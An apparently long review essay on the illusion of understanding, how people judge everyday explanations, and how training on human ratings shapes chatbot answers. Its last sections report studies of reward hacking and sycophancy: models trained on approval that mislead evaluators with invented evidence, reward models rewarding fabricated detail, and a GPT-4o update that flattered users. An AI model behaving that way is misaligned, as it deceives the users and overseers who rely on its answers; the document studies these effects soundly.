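Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla (2010) attributed the illusion of understanding to abstract thinking. They found that people rated their understanding lower, and changed their ratings less, when asked about how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when asked about how a ballpoint pen works. In another experiment, they first had people explain either why they did everyday things such as getting dressed, which encourages thinking about general purposes, or how they did them, which encourages thinking about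 concrete steps. This changed the size of the illusion but not the first ratings. The unchanged first ratings don't fit their account very well, because abstract thinking should have raised them if it inflates people's sense of understanding. The difference must have arisen later, when people wrote their explanations or rated themselves again.

People's ratings may also reflect what they think they ought to know. In earlier experiments by Gaviria and Corredor, the illusion was larger for topics that people thought it more desirable to understand. They tested this again in 2024 with 255 students, who rated how well they understood events in their country's history. Some had to remember dot patterns and syllables under time pressure while they made their first ratings, to stop them from thinking carefully. This time, neither the desirability of the topic nor the distraction had a direct effect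 on the illusion. In an unplanned analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks had a larger illusion. This may mean that accurate self-assessment takes effort, but the researchers found the link only after their main predictions had failed, so it needs testing again.

### Ratings for things nobody explained

Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that after people explained one thing, their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things also fell. After explaining a zip, for example, they thought they knew less about how snow forms. On the usual account, explaining lowers ratings because it exposes particular gaps, as when someone trying to explain a zip realises that she never knew how the teeth lock. That does not account for the lower ratings for snow, because explaining a zip reveals nothing about how snow forms.

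Meyers extended this work with six preregistered experiments in a University of Waterloo thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*. The wider drop appeared consistently. For example, people rated their understanding of speedometers lower after explaining helicopters or zips. Contrary to the 2002 findings, people also showed the illusion for the plots of familiar films, but they still did not show it for common procedures.

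These results mean that the standard experiment, which asks people to rate only the thing they explained, can overstate how much of the drop in ratings comes from gaps they found in their knowledge of it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people who explain a zip lower their rating for zips by 1 point and their rating for snow by 0.6. Only the remaining 0.4 points can come from gaps they found in their knowledge of zips, but a researcher who collected only the zip ratings would attribute the full point to those gaps.

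Meyers proposes in the thesis that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in what they know about it and also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things for a while. To support the first effect, Meyers had ChatGPT grade the explanations and found that people who had overestimated their understanding by more also lowered their ratings by more, but only for the things they had explained.

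Some of that link may come from how the two figures are calculated. If both use a person's first rating, someone who happens to rate themselves too high at first will appear to have both a larger overestimate and a larger drop. This could produce a correlation even if people discovered no gaps in their understanding.

The wider drop in ratings may also be rational. A person who was sure she could explain a zip and then couldn't has learned that her sense of understanding is unreliable, so she has reason to trust it less when she rates her understanding of snow. It is harder to say how far she should lower her other ratings. One failure is weak evidence about everything else she knows, and the doubt it causes seems to be temporary.

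### Chance and changing standards

Critics of before-and-after experiments often raise regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low scores to be closer to average the second time. Suppose a man understands both zips and locks at level 4, but his ratings vary by chance and today he rates zips 5 and locks 3. If a researcher asks him to explain only zips because he rated them higher, his next rating for zips will probably fall back towards 4 even if he learns nothing from explaining. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* discusses this problem in connection with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the people who perform worst tend to overrate themselves most.

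The standard experiment largely avoids regression to the mean because researchers choose what people will explain without looking at their first ratings. Ratings that are too high by chance should then be about as common as ratings that are too low, so regression alone should not change the average. It is a greater danger when researchers select the people or topics with the highest first ratings and then find that these ratings drop the most.

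A change in how people read the scale is harder to rule out. At first, someone might rate her understanding of a zip as 5 because she thinks she knows more than most people. After trying to write a full explanation, she might take 5 to mean that she could describe most of the mechanism, and give herself a 3 even if her opinion of her knowledge hasn't changed. The training at the start of the experiment is meant to prevent this, but participants only read an example of deep understanding, and trying to produce one might still change how they use the scale.

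A change in standards would also explain why ratings for snow fall, since people would apply the new standard to everything, and why ratings for cooking pasta stay the same, since most people can meet a strict standard for that. In the last of Meyers's experiments, people showed no illusion when the things they rated included common procedures. One guess is that they understood from the start what a high rating should mean because the list included something they could really explain.

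Researchers could separate a change in standards from a loss of confidence by asking people to predict how many out of ten questions about zips they could answer correctly. The meaning of "seven out of ten" doesn't shift as the meaning of a rating of 5 can, and the researchers could check the prediction.

### Whether explaining a policy moderates opinions

If people hold extreme opinions partly because they overestimate their understanding, explaining a policy might moderate those opinions. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) tested this with 198 Americans and six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. After participants explained how two of the policies worked, their average rating of their own understanding of those policies fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7.

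Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. The researchers scored extremity from 0 for a neutral opinion to 3 for one strongly for or against. Among people who gave their opinion before and after explaining, the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to sound less certain after a poor explanation, so the researchers had a second group give their opinion only after explaining. This group averaged 1.19.

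The participants were not very confident before explaining, since 3.82 is just below the middle of the scale. People can overestimate their understanding without rating it highly, but these figures are not evidence that the public is sure it understands the flat tax.

In a second experiment, Fernbach and colleagues compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's opinion. Their analysis included 112 people, only 47 of whom explained. As before, those who explained became more moderate, while those who listed reasons did not. The researchers reasoned that someone can support a policy by appealing to a value or a rule without knowing how the policy works, so giving reasons need not reveal ignorance. In a third experiment, people who had explained a policy donated less to groups that campaigned on it.

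Much larger experiments did not confirm these effects. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment with 306 people and then with 405, and tested the third with 343. People again said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but none of the key effects was statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, a catalogue entry on attempts to repeat the 2013 study, lists another failed attempt, in which Walker and colleagues (2023) found that people's positions were more extreme when they set out their understanding of a policy.

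One possible reason is that people start to argue for or against a policy they care about when asked to explain it. Fernbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which thinking about the reasons for an opinion made it more extreme. Another possibility is that many political opinions do not depend much on understanding. Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, later found with Marc-Lluís Vives that explaining seemed to moderate opinions on issues that people judge by their consequences, but not on issues where they are defending a value they will not compromise. A person who opposes a policy on principle can admit that she does not know how it works and still oppose it.

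Humiston's (2023) MIT thesis, *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, reports that exposing the illusion can make people harder to persuade. Explaining seems to make people humbler about what they know without reliably making them more open to other views. Its value as a remedy for jargon does not depend on the political findings, because writing an explanation directly lowered people's satisfaction with circular explanations full of jargon.

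### Searching for explanations online

Receiving an explanation should improve people's understanding, so higher ratings afterwards don't by themselves indicate an illusion of understanding. Researchers look instead for increases that the material people read or watched cannot justify.

People's ratings of their own understanding can rise even when they have learned hardly anything. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes an experiment in which people became more confident that they could land a plane after watching a video of a pilot doing so, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another study, people thought they understood a phenomenon better when they read that scientists understood it than when they read that scientists did not, although they had learned nothing about the phenomenon itself.

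Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil (2015) found something similar with internet searches. Some people looked up answers to questions such as how a zip works, and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things without help, such as why cloudy nights are warmer. The people who had searched gave higher ratings, even when the comparison group had read the same explanations for the same length of time. They also gave higher ratings when the search engine had returned nothing useful.

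The researchers concluded that people with internet access mistake some of the information online for their own knowledge. A successful search might also put someone in a confident mood, but that can't easily explain why ratings were higher even after useless searches. Another possibility is that someone who has been using a search engine forgets the instruction to judge her knowledge without one, and rates how well she could explain cloudy nights if she looked them up. She would then have misread the question rather than overestimated what she knows. The result could be much the same for a lay reader, because in both cases she would feel no need to find out more until someone asked her to explain.

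### Watching physics videos

Learners who watched Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's misleading physics video were as sure that they had understood as learners who watched the correct one. The researchers point out that people often just watch such a video and do nothing else with it. Unless they solve a problem or explain the idea to someone, nothing shows them that they have misunderstood. The researchers also worry that learners with this false confidence will see further lessons on the topic as unnecessary.

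Ordinary teaching can have the same effect. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer cite a study by Yates and Marek in which students usually left an introductory biology course with more confidence in their knowledge and with more misconceptions, some of which probably came from their teachers. The students presumably learned many correct things too, so some of their confidence was justified, but they had no way to tell which of their new beliefs were correct.

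The video experiment did not ask learners to explain force and then rate their understanding again. Doing so might not have helped those who saw the misleading video. Explaining exposes missing steps, but the mistaken idea that a moving body stores force and gradually uses it up has no obvious missing step. A learner could explain it fluently and become more confident in it.

### Asking a chatbot

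A preprint, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, tested whether it matters that an explanation comes through a chatbot. It divided 102 university students into three groups. The first group put four questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. The second received the same texts directly, and the third received no answers. All the students then predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations and rated them.

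The students who used the chatbot showed the largest gap between their predictions and their later ratings of themselves. They also explained less accurately than the students who received the texts directly. Because both groups had the same texts, the content cannot account for the difference. Students may read less carefully when they can get an explanation immediately on request, or they may expect to be able to ask again.

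The study had only about 34 students in each group, so it needs repeating. The gap is also ambiguous, because it would grow if students' predictions were too high or if they judged themselves more harshly afterwards. Students who had written worse explanations had good reason to judge themselves harshly. Human coders assessed the explanations, but the study also used computer measures, including length and variety of vocabulary, which a student can increase without understanding anything better.

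Newer evidence suggests the opposite. In two studies completed in spring 2026, one with 223 University of New Hampshire students and the other with 290 people recruited online, some participants used ChatGPT to find answers to questions, while others thought about the answers without help. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to new, unrelated questions. Those who had used ChatGPT were less confident than the others.

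This does not directly contradict the preprint, which asked students about the same questions they had put to the chatbot. People might feel they have mastered what ChatGPT has just told them but know little about anything else. The result does conflict with the internet search experiments, which also asked about unrelated questions and found more confidence. Search engines have traditionally given people links to read and piece together, which may feel like their own work, whereas ChatGPT gives them a finished answer. That answer might also raise their standard for a good explanation, so they would rate themselves lower without believing they know less.

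The comparison groups also differed. In some of the search experiments, the people who did not search read the same explanations, while in the New Hampshire studies they only thought about the questions without reading anything. Reading might have changed people's confidence even without ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would need to compare a chatbot, a search engine and a plain text with the same content, then ask people about both the topics they had read about and new ones. They would also need to test what people could explain, since a drop in confidence after using ChatGPT could make people's ratings of their own understanding more or less accurate.

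## Studies of explanations that people write and rate in everyday settings

When people rate explanations that others wrote for everyday purposes, they tend to prefer longer ones with more causes. This seems to contradict the experiments with alien diseases, in which people leaned towards a single cause. But the two kinds of study gave people different tasks, and real explanations differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what readers are responding to.

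### Why researchers collect real explanations

The explanations compared in laboratory studies usually differ in only one feature, but in ordinary text several features tend to vary together. Someone who knows a subject well, for example, may write a longer answer that also names more causes and is better phrased. The Psychonomic Society's commentary *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* points out that everyday explanation involves many concerns that theories of good scientific explanation have mostly ignored.

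Readers of real explanations encounter many features at once. Researchers can use a collection of these explanations to find which features go with high ratings, but they can't tell from the collection alone which features caused those ratings.

### Answers from Reddit

Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) took explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations and vote on the answers. They chose eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each. Each of 235 Americans read one answer, rated how good an explanation it was, and then rated it on 20 other attributes. The researchers also counted the words and causes in each answer. The table shows how strongly some of these features correlated with judged quality.

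| Feature of the answer | Correlation with judged quality |
|---|---|
| Its parts fit together | 0.82 |
| It is well articulated | 0.79 |
| It has gaps | −0.65 |
| Number of root causes | 0.64 |
| Number of words | 0.60 |
| It is complex | 0.49 |
| It fits what the reader already knows | 0.47 |
| Average number of steps from root cause to phenomenon | 0.08 |

Of the 20 rated attributes, 14 predicted quality, and six still did after a strict correction for testing many attributes. Those six included the top three in the table and whether the answer seemed true. Readers also preferred answers that they thought an expert had written. How credible or relevant they found the evidence did not significantly predict quality, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate link.

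The correlations are based on only 24 answers, each rated by about ten people. By a simple calculation, the true correlation between complexity and quality could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.75.

The readers also all rated quality before the other attributes. A reader who had just called an answer good may then have rated its truth and coherence generously, so some of these ratings could be results of liking the answer rather than reasons for it. Explanations can also affect belief in what they explain. According to Tešić and Hahn, research has consistently found that explaining an event makes people more confident in the event itself.

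Zemla and colleagues had expected people to rate simpler answers higher. To find out why people preferred complex ones, they diagrammed the causes in each answer and counted the root causes, those that the answer left unexplained. Answers with more root causes got higher ratings, whereas Pacer and Lombrozo had found that people preferred fewer. Longer chains of causes made no difference to ratings, even though readers disliked gaps. Perhaps a long chain can still lack the step a reader needs. Someone who reads that leaves change colour because chlorophyll breaks down may wonder what breaks it down, and extra detail about why chlorophyll is green would not answer that.

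The choice of questions may have favoured complex explanations. The researchers picked questions that had attracted many answers and votes, and left out natural science. Johnson and colleagues found that people expect social events to have more causes than physical ones, so a single cause may have seemed too simple for these topics in particular.

### Joining two explanations together

In a second experiment, Zemla and colleagues controlled the number of causes directly. For each of six questions, they wrote two explanations with entirely different causes, then combined them to make a third. One question was why China's population was still growing after 35 years of the one-child policy. The first explanation was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural families. The second was that people were living longer and wealthy couples could afford the fines.

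Ninety people each read one of the three explanations for every question. For all six questions, the combined explanation scored higher than the average of the two separate ones, and 75 of the 90 people gave combined explanations higher ratings on average. The combined explanation was clearly better than the more popular of the two separate ones for only three questions. Most of the combined explanations had more causes than people had said a good answer should include, but none scored lower than either of the explanations it combined.

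Zemla and colleagues describe these explanations as differing only in the number of causes, but the combined ones were also about twice as long. Readers might also have rated a combined explanation by whichever part they preferred. Suppose half of the readers would give the first explanation 6 and the second 4, and the other half would do the opposite. Each explanation then averages 5. If everyone rates the combination by the part they prefer, it averages 6, even though the number of causes doesn't affect anyone's rating.

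### Why everyday readers might want more causes

Adding a cause to an explanation makes the whole explanation less likely to be true, but makes the phenomenon more likely to happen if the explanation is true. In a hypothetical example, two independent causes each have an 80% chance of being real, and each real cause has a 50% chance of producing the phenomenon. An explanation with one cause has an 80% chance of being true and, if true, gives the phenomenon a 50% chance of happening. With both causes, those chances become 64% and 75%.

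Zemla and colleagues think that readers of everyday explanations mostly accept that the causes are real and judge whether those causes are enough to make the phenomenon seem inevitable. In the alien experiments, the diseases always produced the symptoms, so both explanations made the symptoms inevitable and people could only judge which was more likely to be true. This account is plausible and consistent with the later finding that people treat complexity as a sign that an explanation fits the evidence. To test it properly, researchers would have to make simple and complex everyday explanations predict the phenomenon equally well and see whether the preference for complex ones disappeared.

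If Zemla and colleagues are right, readers may accept causes that are not real. Their example is an explanation that attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, when the rate had risen slightly. This is not a very good example, because the figure they cite is the crude death rate, or deaths per thousand people, which can rise in an ageing population even while people live longer.

Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose instead that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event. They described invented events, such as a university having a great year, with either one detail or three. People expected the more detailed events to need more complex explanations (5.59 against 4.95 out of 9). When every event had two details, people also expected a more complex explanation if one detail was good news and the other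 bad, so description length can't be the only reason.

In another of their studies, 523 people rated explanations that earlier participants had written. For each extra point of complexity on a ten-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points for events with three details and by 0.24 points for events with one. So the match between the complexity of the explanation and that of the event mattered somewhat, as Lim and Oppenheimer predicted, but people preferred more complex explanations even for the simpler events.

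The complexity ratings largely reflected length. They correlated at 0.87 with the number of words but only 0.45 with the number of causes. Most writers gave one or two causes whatever the event, and the explanations that seemed more complex gave more detail about those causes. A preference for more words may therefore differ from a preference for more causes, although both look like a preference for complexity.

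### Thousands of answers to "why" questions

Sulik, van Paridon and Lupyan (2023) had laypeople write and rate thousands of answers to "why" questions on a range of subjects. The best predictor of how satisfying people found an answer was whether it had functional or mechanistic content. For example, an answer to why cars have radiators could give the function (to stop the engine overheating) or the mechanism (coolant carries heat from the engine to the radiator, where air takes it away). Sulik and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be good in more than one way.

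In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), some participants explained what a self-driving vehicle had done and others rated the explanations. Explanations in terms of mechanism or purpose scored higher than counterfactual ones, which describe how things could have gone differently.

In the study by Sulik and colleagues, writers were better at judging how accurate their explanations were than how satisfying other people would find them. This may be because writers can check an explanation against what they know, but how satisfying it is depends on what the reader knows and wants to find out. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants were also poor at predicting how others would rate their explanations. The ability most strongly linked to writing satisfying explanations was solving insight problems, which are puzzles whose answer tends to come suddenly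 after a change of approach.

Sulik and colleagues set out to explain why explanations that seem equally accurate can differ a good deal in how satisfying they are. Even if ratings of accuracy and satisfaction matched closely, that would not show that laypeople can recognise a correct explanation. A reader who knows little about radiators, for example, can only judge how accurate an explanation of them seems.

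### Whether satisfying explanations teach more

In *Motivated to learn*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2022) used questions such as why some stars explode, along with their answers, from textbooks and popular question-and-answer books. Across five studies, people were more satisfied with answers that they felt had taught them something useful, and the last study indicated that this feeling partly caused their satisfaction. However, multiple-choice and recall tests gave only weak evidence that people had learned more from satisfying answers.

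The feeling of having learned something also accounts for some of the appeal of irrelevant science. In one of the studies, people preferred explanations that included uninformative material from a more basic science, and their belief that they had learned from that material fully explained the preference.

In these studies, people who were more satisfied with an answer were no less curious about the original question, and they were more curious about related ones. This is reassuring, because Trout and Nguyen both feared that people who feel they understand will stop inquiring. But the findings are correlations between ratings, and the answers came from published books, so most were presumably correct. The studies don't show what happens when someone is satisfied with a wrong answer.

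### Whether longer explanations are better

Readers fairly consistently prefer longer everyday explanations. In the Reddit study, word count and the number of root causes each predicted quality when analysed together. Once the researchers also controlled for how well articulated the answers were, length was no longer a significant predictor, so readers may have been responding to good writing that happened to be long. In the vehicle study, short explanations of every type scored worse, and the researchers suspected that the people who wrote them had made less effort. Lim and Oppenheimer also cite meta-analyses by O'Keefe in which people favoured arguments with figures and named sources, even when these details made the arguments longer.

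If careless writers tend to stop early, a longer explanation is more likely to come from a careful writer. But none of these studies checked whether the longer explanations were more accurate. The events in Lim and Oppenheimer's study were fictional, so the baseball team's bad seasons had no true explanation, yet people still preferred the more elaborate explanations. A longer explanation can include more of the steps a reader needs, but it also makes more claims that could be wrong.

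### Judging how much a writer knows

Readers who cannot check an explanation may try to judge the person who wrote it. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*. They had 100 people describe pictures on subjects such as basketball and classic rock and answer 30 multiple-choice questions on each subject. Another 160 people read descriptions by two of the writers and guessed which writer had scored higher.

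Evaluators correctly identified the higher-scoring writer 65% of the time after reading one description from each, typically about seven words long, and 74% of the time after reading twelve from each. For comparison, someone who knew both writers' scores on half of the questions would correctly predict the better scorer on the other half only 79% of the time.

The number of specific statements in a description indicated how much its writer knew. A specific statement gives information that people could not get just by looking at the picture. "Stephen King, the writer of Jurassic Park" contains two, the second of which is false because Michael Crichton wrote it. Writers who got more than 90% of the questions right made an average of 1.68 specific statements per description, compared with 0.55 for those who got fewer than half right. The correlation between knowledge and number of words was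 only 0.10, although people did write slightly more about subjects they had chosen as their strengths.

Bower and colleagues then estimated how much each statement should count:

log odds that A knows more than B = constant + 0.22 × (A's specific statements − B's) − 0.26 × (A's false statements − B's)

A false statement counts twice in this formula because it is also specific, so its net effect is close to zero (0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04). A similar formula for the evaluators' choices had weights of 0.32 for specific statements and −0.36 for false ones, and the weight for false statements was multiplied by the evaluator's own score on the questions. The table shows how much one more statement from A multiplies the odds under each formula.

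| | One more true statement | One more false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that A really knows more | × 1.25 | × 0.96 |
| Odds that an evaluator who scored 50% picks A | × 1.38 | × 1.15 |
| Odds that an evaluator who scored 90% picks A | × 1.38 | × 1.00 |

The knowledgeable evaluators gave false statements no credit, which was about right. The less knowledgeable evaluators gave false statements some credit, but less than half as much as they gave true ones on the log scale. Bower and colleagues say that less knowledgeable evaluators gave credit for specific statements whether or not they were true. That is a little too strong, since these evaluators got half of the questions right.

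Evaluators' knowledge of the subject correlated only modestly (0.23) with how often they chose correctly. This is probably because just 14% of the specific statements were false, so a novice who believed them all rarely went wrong. The writers also had no reason to bluff, and were told to describe a picture in general terms if they knew nothing specific about it.

Describing a picture is also much simpler than explaining how something works, and a writer who can name every player on a basketball team may not be able to explain why the team loses. Still, specific detail, unlike length, was a sign of knowledge in this study, because people who lacked knowledge mostly left the details out. Bower and colleagues warn that this pattern does not hold for generative search engines, whose answers often seem fluent and informative but contain unsupported statements and inaccurate citations.

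## How training on human ratings shapes machine-written explanations

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so chatbots tend to use more of the features that raters like. Researchers have measured this effect for length and formatting, and they have weaker evidence of it for confident wording. The training can also improve the content of answers. Developers have learned to correct some of the biases, though they occasionally overcorrect.

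### From ratings to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Preference training usually comes next. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly as follows:

1. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
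2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model's scores translate into predicted choices like this:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

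If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is about 73%. The comparisons record which answer a rater chose but not why, so if raters chose answers for their headings, answers with headings will score higher.

Commercial developers train their models on more than what people like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several things the company's reward signals are meant to measure, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

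### Why selection favours surface appeal

Suppose a rater scores explanations like this:

score = a × quality + b × surface appeal + noise

Here a and b are the weights the rater gives to quality and to surface appeal. In this example, there is no noise and both weights are 1. A model writes four explanations, one for each combination of quality (4 or 6) and appeal (4 or 6). The rater sees two of them, picked at random, and keeps the one with the higher score, tossing a coin if they tie. Before selection, quality and appeal both average 5. The table shows the winner's average quality and appeal across the six possible pairs, and how they change when appeal varies more.

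| | Winner's quality | Winner's appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal is 4 or 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Appeal is 2 or 8 | 5.33 | 7 |
| Appeal is 2 or 8, and the rater cannot judge quality (a = 0) | 5 | 7 |

In the second row, a good but plain explanation (6 + 2 = 8) loses to a weak but attractive one (4 + 8 = 12). Quality still rises a little, because the rater picks the better explanation when two look equally attractive. In the third row, the rater is like the patient with her leaflet, and quality doesn't improve at all.

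Surface appeal probably varies more than substance in practice, because it is easy to produce. Any model can add headings or leave out "probably", but it can supply a missing step about how cells read RNA only if it knows the step. If none of its attempts contains that step, the rater can't choose an explanation that includes it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. When training pushes a model only gently, the average amount of any feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward, meaning how far the two rise and fall together across the model's own answers. If quality and appeal are unrelated, this gives:

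change in quality ∝ a × variance of quality

change in appeal ∝ b × variance of appeal

In the second row of the table, the variance is 1 for quality and 9 for appeal. Appeal gained six times as much as quality, not nine times, because gains are proportional to variances when selection is weak, and keeping the better of two is stronger selection than that.

If a model's better explanations also tend to look better, the change in quality gains an extra term, b × the covariance of quality and appeal. Raters who cannot check the model's explanations can then still improve them, because appeal is a sign of quality among that model's answers.

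Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. Their result implies that training cannot do much to increase sycophancy in a model that almost never shows it, since there are hardly any sycophantic responses to select.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested the covariance rule directly. They retrained reward models to give more or less credit for features such as headings, lists and closing summaries. Before training a small language model with these reward models, they forecast how it would respond. The forecasts explained 82% of the standardised change in headings, lists and length after 200 training steps. This figure excludes two of the eight altered reward models, under a rule fixed in advance, because training with them produced many answers that hit the length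 limit.

### Early findings on length and confidence

A bias toward longer answers was the first to attract much attention. Singhal and colleagues trained small models on three sets of preferences. On one set of general questions, training increased the average answer from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. In two of the three settings, longer answers accounted for at least 70% of the gain in reward.

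The researchers then replaced the reward model with a rule that scored answers only by length. On the general questions, language models simulating human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after normal training. These simulated raters may have liked long answers, but they can't have judged by length alone, because the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time.

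People's votes show a similar pattern. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length, headings, bold text and lists to the statistical model that ranks the chatbots. They divided the difference in length by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens counted for much more between short answers than between long ones. Length had by far the largest effect. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may also have been better, and that their method can't separate the effect of length from that of quality.

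Confident wording can hide mistakes from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for errors in answers that models had written in a cautious or an assertive tone, and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, though they contained fewer.

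Overall ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may simply have sounded more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which had gone through extensive preference training, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. This is weak evidence about training, since the models differed in many other ways. Assertive wording was also a poor guide to a model's internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.06 between the two.

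### When approval rises and correctness does not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval can make people worse at judging its output. One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answer, and another wrote computer programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more if they were right. The training barely changed how often the models were correct.

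| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's acceptance of wrong outputs rose more than their overall approval, so their acceptance of correct outputs must have risen less or fallen. They became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones (discrimination), not just more likely to accept any output (acceptance bias). After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. In one case, a model made up economic statistics, and the person judging its output cited them as a reason to agree.

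Giving the raters who supply the training data more time might not have prevented this. The raters behind the second row had no time limit, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose about as much as in the first row. But the models were small by today's standards, and the people who later judged the models' answers had little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

### What newer reward models pay for

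*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team as the forecasting study, measured how much of a rise in reward reflects better answers. The researchers trained small models against weak reward models and scored the results with two stronger reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain did not appear in the stronger reward models' scores. The rest did, so training also improved the answers, and their quality levelled off without collapsing.

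Neither of the two weak reward models used for this training could check facts. One gave high scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. The other gave high scores to answers that seemed diligent, and models trained on it left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. The stronger models, not people, made all the comparisons used to train both reward models. The experiment therefore shows how a reward model can distort the preferences it learns from, whatever those preferences are.

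Wang and colleagues also examined three series of public models at successive stages of training. The share of answers with formatting such as headings and lists rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training.

Raters seem to want some of this formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at comparisons that developers used to train popular reward models. When only one of two answers had a structure such as a list, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time. They then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time and asked both people and reward models to choose. The reward models' preference for structure largely matched people's, but their preference for vague answers did not. On the pairs that tested vagueness, the models disagreed with most human raters more than half the time.

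Reward models still penalise expressions of doubt. In *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), all five reward models tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to correct answers made the reward models 22.6% less accurate on average at identifying them. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model could otherwise judge correctly, the model preferred the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Such scores reward a language model for sounding sure and agreeable, but Fein and colleagues did not train any models to test whether they learn to do so.

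### Corrections for style

Developers can correct a reward model's biases, but they sometimes overcorrect. Several of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested were trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers. On school mathematics problems, these models were less likely to prefer a correct answer over a wrong one if the correct answer was wordy. The researchers could reduce this bias, and the bias against answers that express doubt, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The same method could not stop reward models from favoring agreement with mistaken users without also making them favor agreement less when users were right.

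Other methods act during training. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that adding a term to the training of reward models made them rank shorter answers higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature lost. This brought the reward models closer to people on vagueness, but slightly further from them on structure and agreement with the user. It is unclear how far such corrections should go. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often have good reason to prefer a longer answer, because it contains more detail and supporting evidence.

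Public rankings now make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time. The successor to Chatbot Arena began correcting some of its votes for a bias towards the answer on the left in May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). But developers can still use the votes to choose between models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some had privately tested variants of their models and reported only selected scores. This is the same kind of selection as in the worked example, applied to whole models instead of explanations. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that one of its Llama 4 entries was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

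Users' ratings can outweigh expert judgment, as they did at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly by rewarding answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Some expert testers had said before the release that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users who tried it liked it. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI believes the thumbs-up data helped to weaken the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

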